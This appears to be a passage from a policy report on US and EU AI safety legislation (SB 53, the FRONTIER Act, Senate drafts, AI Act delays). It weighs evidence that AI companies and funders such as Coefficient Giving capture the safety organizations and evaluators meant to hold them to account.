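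Suppose SB 53 produces one unit of safety benefit a year, and a federal law would replace it but produce nothing in its first year. Over four years, SB 53 would produce four units, so the federal law would have to be a third more effective in its remaining three years to match it. The FRONTIER Act could plausibly do that if the Commerce Department enforced it well. The federal law would need less of an advantage if companies kept publishing their frameworks voluntarily during the first-year gap, and more if states would otherwise have passed stronger laws during the four years.

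On this evidence, the trade looks worthwhile for safety organizations only if state laws stay in force until the federal duties begin. That would remove the first-year gap and add little burden for the companies, which already have to comply with SB 53.

### The Senate's draft

The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on July 23, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no further action. Senators were meanwhile working on their own bill. Thune, Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar led the talks, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The article draws on a Reuters report based on unnamed aides and others close to the talks.

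The draft would create a duty of care requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. SB 53 holds a company only to its own standards, whereas a duty of care could let a judge decide that those standards were too low. It is unclear how the Senate would enforce the duty. The government could also block the release of certain unsafe models, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court.

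This would be much closer to SB 1047 than to the law California enacted. The negotiators still disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. Cruz had canceled a committee session on AI before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety.

Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana proposed requiring a "kill switch" that companies would control themselves. He thought a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms and probably in the weeks after them, according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

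### Prospects in the new Congress

Two House plans appeared on November 19, about two weeks after the election. Trahan published a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline for a separate bill, which Jacobs' office described as sweeping (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The effect of either plan on SB 53 depends mainly on whether it lets states keep stricter laws. If it does, the federal rules would set a minimum and California could keep any stricter requirements in SB 53.

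Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again. Democrats will then control both houses, but Trump will still be president. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londoño (2026) points out that strong AI legislation would have to survive his veto, which Congress can override only with a two-thirds vote in each house. Londoño, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, hopes this will produce lighter rules.

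The president's veto could block a stronger federal law, but it also protects SB 53. A Democratic Congress is unlikely to override state laws without getting substantial duties in return, and the president may refuse to sign a bill that includes them. If neither side gives way, California's law stays in force. SB 53's sponsors now have the advantage that Baumgartner and colleagues found for defenders of existing policy in Washington. Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, will also be in the House to defend it.

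Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects state laws to keep differing but thinks the election could still bring a federal standard. Another serious AI incident would make one more likely, since Trahan had already accepted an override because of Mythos that she might otherwise have refused.

### The European Union's delay

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of changes to simplify the EU's digital laws, including the AI Act. Parliament and the Council reached a deal on the AI changes in May 2026. The main delays are to the Act's rules for high-risk systems.

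| AI Act rules | Original date | New date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and education | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |

Companies also got a few more months to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content from systems already on sale.

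The Commission justified the high-risk delay partly by pointing out that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. This argument would have been harder to make for general-purpose models, because the Code of Practice had been available since July 2025. The small organizations that helped finish the Code may therefore have protected the general-purpose rules from delay as well as shaping them, though no official is known to have cited the Code as a reason for not delaying them.

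The delay was a bigger loss for digital rights groups, which had campaigned for years against discrimination in areas such as hiring and policing. Several of them had helped win the duties for general-purpose models, which took effect on time, but people affected by high-risk systems will wait another 16 months for most of their protections.

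## Funding records and expert interviews: the question of capture

Critics use the word "capture" for several accusations. Some say that AI companies shape the rules to suit themselves, some that safety rules protect large companies from smaller rivals, and some that the safety organizations depend on an AI company's money. Much of the evidence comes from grant records, which show who paid whom, and interviews, which show what well-placed people believe. Neither shows what a legislator or a nonprofit would have decided without the money.

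### How companies influence the rules

In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues define capture as a policy outcome that harms the public interest and results from industry influence. Under this definition, lobbying for a good rule isn't capture, nor is lobbying unsuccessfully for a bad one.

The study included 17 interviews in January and February 2024, mostly with American experts, among them congressional staff, academics, think-tank researchers and foundation grantmakers. The interviewers did not contact anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. They showed interviewees a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

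| Channel | What companies do | Interviews (of 17) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agenda-setting | Steer officials toward certain problems and solutions | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby, meet officials privately, hold dinners and panels | 13 |
| Academic capture | Fund university research or supply the computing it needs | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold facts or release only flattering ones | 9 |
| Status | Use the prestige of their engineers and executives | 7 |
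| Media capture | Pay for content or host events with news outlets | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Give money or favors to politicians | 4 |

The industry's super PACs didn't exist yet, so donations would probably rank higher today. One expert did point to Andreessen Horowitz's 2023 announcement that it would support candidates who shared its views on technology.

Most interviewees feared that company influence would make regulation too weak or prevent it altogether. A former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to fight in the "technical weeds", where they know more than officials do. A small organization with good technical staff can also argue about those details.

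Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured US policy, but there was little policy to capture in early 2024. Wei and colleagues also didn't choose their experts at random, and the table only counts their opinions. Policy experts may notice agenda-setting more than any other channel, even if another channel changes more decisions.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) directly tested one possible channel of capture, in which companies control officials' information by flooding them with technical material. If companies did this, their public comments should contain more of that material than other people's. The study examined 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than others. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited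 more research and more law.

This counts against a simple version of the capture story, but a company that can call an official can influence a rule without being cited. Tran and colleagues also describe earlier research that found businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules. Even a cited comment may have changed nothing. In a study of 854 federal rules, about two-thirds of the agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text.

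A broader count is harder to interpret. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues found 249 instances of what they call capture mechanisms in 100 news articles, 25 of which they gathered themselves and 75 of which came from Reuters. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles they gathered but only 3 percent of the Reuters articles, so the totals depend heavily on the choice of articles. Two people coded each article independently. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35, then settled their differences by discussion. The list of mechanisms also includes hyping a technology and ignoring existing laws, both of which can happen without changing a rule.

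Birhane and colleagues say they do not measure how much capture occurs, although they want policymakers to treat it as an emergency. The official record of the cuts to SB 53 is stronger evidence that companies can weaken a rule. Whether those cuts count as capture depends on whether the public would have been better off with the audits, and people still disagree about that.

### The charge that safety rules protect incumbents

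In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He was still making the charge in August 2026. According to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), the alleged strategy is to frighten the government into passing strict rules that only Anthropic could easily follow, so that start-ups and open-source developers drop out.

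According to Gage, the political network that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz help fund also believes that regulation entrenches incumbents. George Stigler's theory would predict something similar. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) adds that worried lawmakers seek expertise from the dominant technology companies, which have their own interests.

The basic mechanism is real, because some compliance costs don't shrink with the size of the company. Reliable estimates of what SB 53 costs are hard to find, but if full compliance cost $5 million a year, it would take a quarter of the revenue of a start-up that earns $20 million and 1 percent of the revenue of a company that earns $500 million. According to AllMind AI, Anthropic's annualized revenue was $7 billion when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered Sacks in October 2025, so the same cost would have been less than 0.1 percent of its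 revenue.

Amodei replied that SB 53 has exemptions for start-ups, and this answers much of the charge. The start-up in the example would not owe the $5 million, because its revenue is far below the threshold for the heaviest duties. A company that has just crossed that threshold and competes with much richer rivals has the best reason to complain.

Open-source developers have a fairer complaint about some other rules, such as the draft federal purchasing clause that Nvidia said would exclude open models. Safety organizations that help write such clauses could easily exclude open models by accident.

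Only three of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed mentioned using AI policy to affect competition. One said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when training a model costs billions of dollars, since few start-ups could afford to compete anyway. Another thought that companies weren't seeking protection because they had yet to make money from their products, a reason that stopped applying as their revenue grew.

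A former congressional staffer offered a more plausible version, in which a large company asks the government to write its existing practices into law so that competitors have to match them. Anthropic's support for SB 53 fits this version, since the company said the bill would formalize what it already did. But the competitors are mostly other large developers, and safety organizations also want careless companies to have to catch up with careful ones, so a rule can benefit both Anthropic and the public.

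The people who argue about capture usually have money or power at stake. Wei and colleagues question whether some corporate accusations of capture, such as Andreessen Horowitz's, are sincere. On the other side, the investor Reid Hoffman defended Anthropic as "one of the good guys", and Fortune (2025) pointed out that his firm had invested in the company. The positions of the other incumbents are better evidence, since most of the largest AI companies fought SB 1047, which would be odd if they had expected it to protect them.

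### Coefficient Giving's money

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is the biggest current funder in the field, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Their foundation, Good Ventures, made 464 grants worth $357.5 million in 2023, according to Grantable's *Good Ventures Foundation*. Much of its giving has nothing to do with AI, but three of the grants went to organizations that work on technology policy:

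| Recipient | Amount in 2023 |
| --- | --- |
| Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology | $17.9 million |
| Horizon Institute for Public Service | $11.8 million |
| RAND Corporation | $10.5 million |

The Horizon grant is the most controversial. Politico reported in 2023 that Horizon was using Open Philanthropy's money to pay fellows who worked on AI policy in congressional offices and federal agencies. Like the lobbyist Hall and Deardorff describe, a fellow gives a legislator free expert help, but the fellow works inside the legislator's office. Critics worried that this could spread one donor's view of AI risk through Congress.

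The grant shows that the money existed, but not what the fellows advised or whether any bill changed as a result. Wei and colleagues cite another 2023 Politico article, which reported that Google, Microsoft and other technology companies also funded congressional staff who worked on AI. A former staffer told the researchers that technical experts sometimes make an office less likely to choose the most extreme forms of regulation. A fellow paid by a safety donor might therefore have talked a legislator out of a strict rule.

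Gifts from RAND's supporters paid for the study by Wei and colleagues, which came from a RAND center. RAND had received its Good Ventures grant the year before the interviews. The study covered corporate influence and set aside other special interests, presumably including foundations. Studying companies is a reasonable choice, and nothing suggests that a donor asked for it, though someone determined to find capture could build a case from the funding and the study's scope.

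A large funder can still affect its grantees without instructing them. An organization that hopes to renew a grant may avoid subjects its donor dislikes, and this would leave no record. The risk depends on how much of the organization's budget comes from one donor. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research, one of the two groups that investigated OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving.

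### Ties to Anthropic

Some of the links are personal. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, went to work for Anthropic, as Fortune (2025) reported in February. Joe Carlsmith, a senior researcher at Open Philanthropy, left that October to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. He writes in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) that he showed the post to both organizations before publishing it but speaks only for himself.

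Moskovitz also invested in Anthropic early. Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz*, a weak source for financial figures, estimates that he holds between 0.8 and 2.5 percent of the company. It adds that he and Tuna moved $500 million of the stake into a nonprofit vehicle in November 2025.

In an attack posted on social media in September 2026, Bass (2026) argued that Good Ventures' shares in Anthropic make independent evaluation impossible. According to Bass, the shares had grown to be worth more than $7.7 billion and made up most of the foundation's portfolio. METR, which evaluates Anthropic's models, relies on funders who rely on Good Ventures. Bass concluded that METR was effectively "on Anthropic's payroll" and could not risk harming the company.

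The numbers are unconfirmed, and the conclusion doesn't follow from them. A collapse of Anthropic would hurt Good Ventures but probably wouldn't bankrupt it. The foundation had $7.94 billion in assets in 2024 and spent $377 million that year, according to ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation*. If those assets kept their value, they could pay for 21 years of spending at the same rate, even without the shares the foundation reportedly received in 2025.

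METR's critical review of Anthropic's risk report in May 2026 also counts against Bass's argument, because an evaluator on Anthropic's payroll would have had strong reason to accept the company's claims. The review doesn't rule out milder bias.

Future donations are a bigger concern than past ones. Bradley Olson (2026) reports in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares and that about half of its employees participate in a donation-matching program. The company also plans to put 5 percent of its shares into a public benefit fund, which would be worth $75 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation of its November 2026 stock market launch. Semafor calls Coefficient "a favorite of Anthropic executives" and expects it to be one of the two main channels for new AI wealth (*Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon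 Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*).

People inside the movement worry about this too. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, asks what happens when an AI company's employees become the main funders of the organizations meant to oversee it. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Moskovitz and another major donor already hold much of their wealth in AI. If AI companies lost 80 percent of their value, safety organizations could lose several donors at once.

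Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Semafor that one wouldn't necessarily want AI companies "regulating themselves". Anthropic says its new fund won't pay for lobbying or political campaigns. Despite these replies, a nonprofit that hopes for donations from Anthropic's staff still has a reason to criticize OpenAI first. But hundreds of employees giving separately would find it harder to punish a critic than a single company or billionaire would.

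### The statement against Anthropic

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety organized a public attack on the company. *The MisAnthropic Statement* calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accuses it of using "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public while weakening its safety pledges. More than 1,000 people signed the statement within a week, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

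Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic*, summarizes the Center's more specific charges. The Center said that Anthropic warned the public about AI that improves itself while presenting the same ability to investors as an advantage, dropped its unilateral promises to pause development, and lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. The Center's lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047, which legislators weakened partly as Anthropic had requested, so the Center has some knowledge of the subject but may also resent the company.

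The statement is hard to reconcile with the idea that the whole safety field works for Anthropic. Its organizers chose a moment when bad publicity could cost the company and its shareholders a great deal. The signers included Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, another safety nonprofit. But the statement is mainly evidence about the people who signed it, not about evaluators who need Anthropic's cooperation.

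The signers didn't all have the same complaint. They included Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI to advance as fast as possible, Tim Estes, who chairs the pro-AI group Alliance for a Better Future, and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of Anthropic's rival xAI. The statement accuses Anthropic of lobbying for "self-serving regulation", which a safety researcher can take to mean rules that are too weak and an opponent of regulation can take to mean rules that keep out competitors.

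The Future of Life Institute's latest safety index, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), is less critical of Anthropic, but not flattering. Anthropic came first among nine companies with a C+, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index*. The index also lists Anthropic among the companies that once banned military uses of their AI and gradually reversed course. The C+ is some evidence that the first-place ranking was not favoritism, because a group that wanted to help Anthropic sell itself could have given it a better grade.

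### Catastrophic risk and present harms

Some critics think safety organizations unintentionally serve AI companies by drawing attention away from the harm AI already does. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute says Anthropic has focused too much on future catastrophes since its first safety policy and too little on problems such as ordinary chatbot errors, according to the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*. *Brainrot* (2026) argues that policymakers overlook addiction and the loss of human skills, partly because companies and technical researchers set the priorities.

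An AI ethics researcher told Wei and colleagues that companies' emphasis on generating text and images draws attention away from policing, military and surveillance uses. Small safety organizations could make this worse if legislators pass a law on catastrophic risks and then feel that they have dealt with AI. SB 53, for example, does nothing for someone rejected by a biased hiring system.

The founders of the Transparency Coalition, a nonprofit that wants companies to disclose their training data, predicted this problem in *California SB 1047* (Eleveld and Jaisimha, 2024). They called the amended bill a "lapdog" and feared that legislators would think it "took care of all that" and ignore AI in later sessions. Newsom vetoed the bill, so nobody could find out whether they were right about it.

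The European evidence on capture is mixed. Digital rights groups helped safety organizations win the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The EU later delayed the Act's protections in hiring and policing but kept the general-purpose rules on schedule. There is no evidence, however, that the safety organizations caused the delay.

Competition for money is harder to establish. Funding work on catastrophic risk takes money from research on discrimination only if the donor would otherwise have spent it there. Good Ventures also funds scientific research and health programs in poor countries, and might have been more likely to spend the money on those.

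### Does the route still avoid the need for capital?

Small organizations did their most important legislative work before Anthropic made large political donations. SB 53 became law months before the company donated to Public First Action, and the EU's rules for general-purpose AI came even earlier. Small organizations can still draft a bill, testify on it and find allies without a frontier developer's money.

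Defending legislators in elections costs far more, so the capital-scale objection is much stronger here. Anthropic may have supplied as much as half of Public First Action's money. Campaign Legal Center groups the company with OpenAI's executives and Andreessen Horowitz, as part of a small set of donors trying to elect candidates who will advance their preferred policies. Anthropic can influence Public First without giving it orders, because it can stop donating.

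The best test of Public First's independence from Anthropic would be a candidate whom the group backed against Anthropic's wishes. Scott Wiener comes closest, because he and Anthropic had disagreed over SB 1047. But Anthropic backed his next bill, so helping him win a seat in Congress showed little independence. A legislator who wanted to ban the release of risky models, as SB 1047 would have done, would be a better test.

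Other donors could reduce the dependence. Teachers' unions have funded Guardrails Alliance, and Gage lists Dream NYC, a group supported by employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street. More donors would make it harder for one company to decide which laws to defend, although many of those donors would still owe their wealth to AI.

The safety side may also overestimate how much of this money it needs. It spent money to support Alex Bores, but he lost to a candidate who supported the same safety law. If election spending changes few results, a small organization that turned down a frontier developer's help would lose less than it fears, and it could criticize that developer freely.
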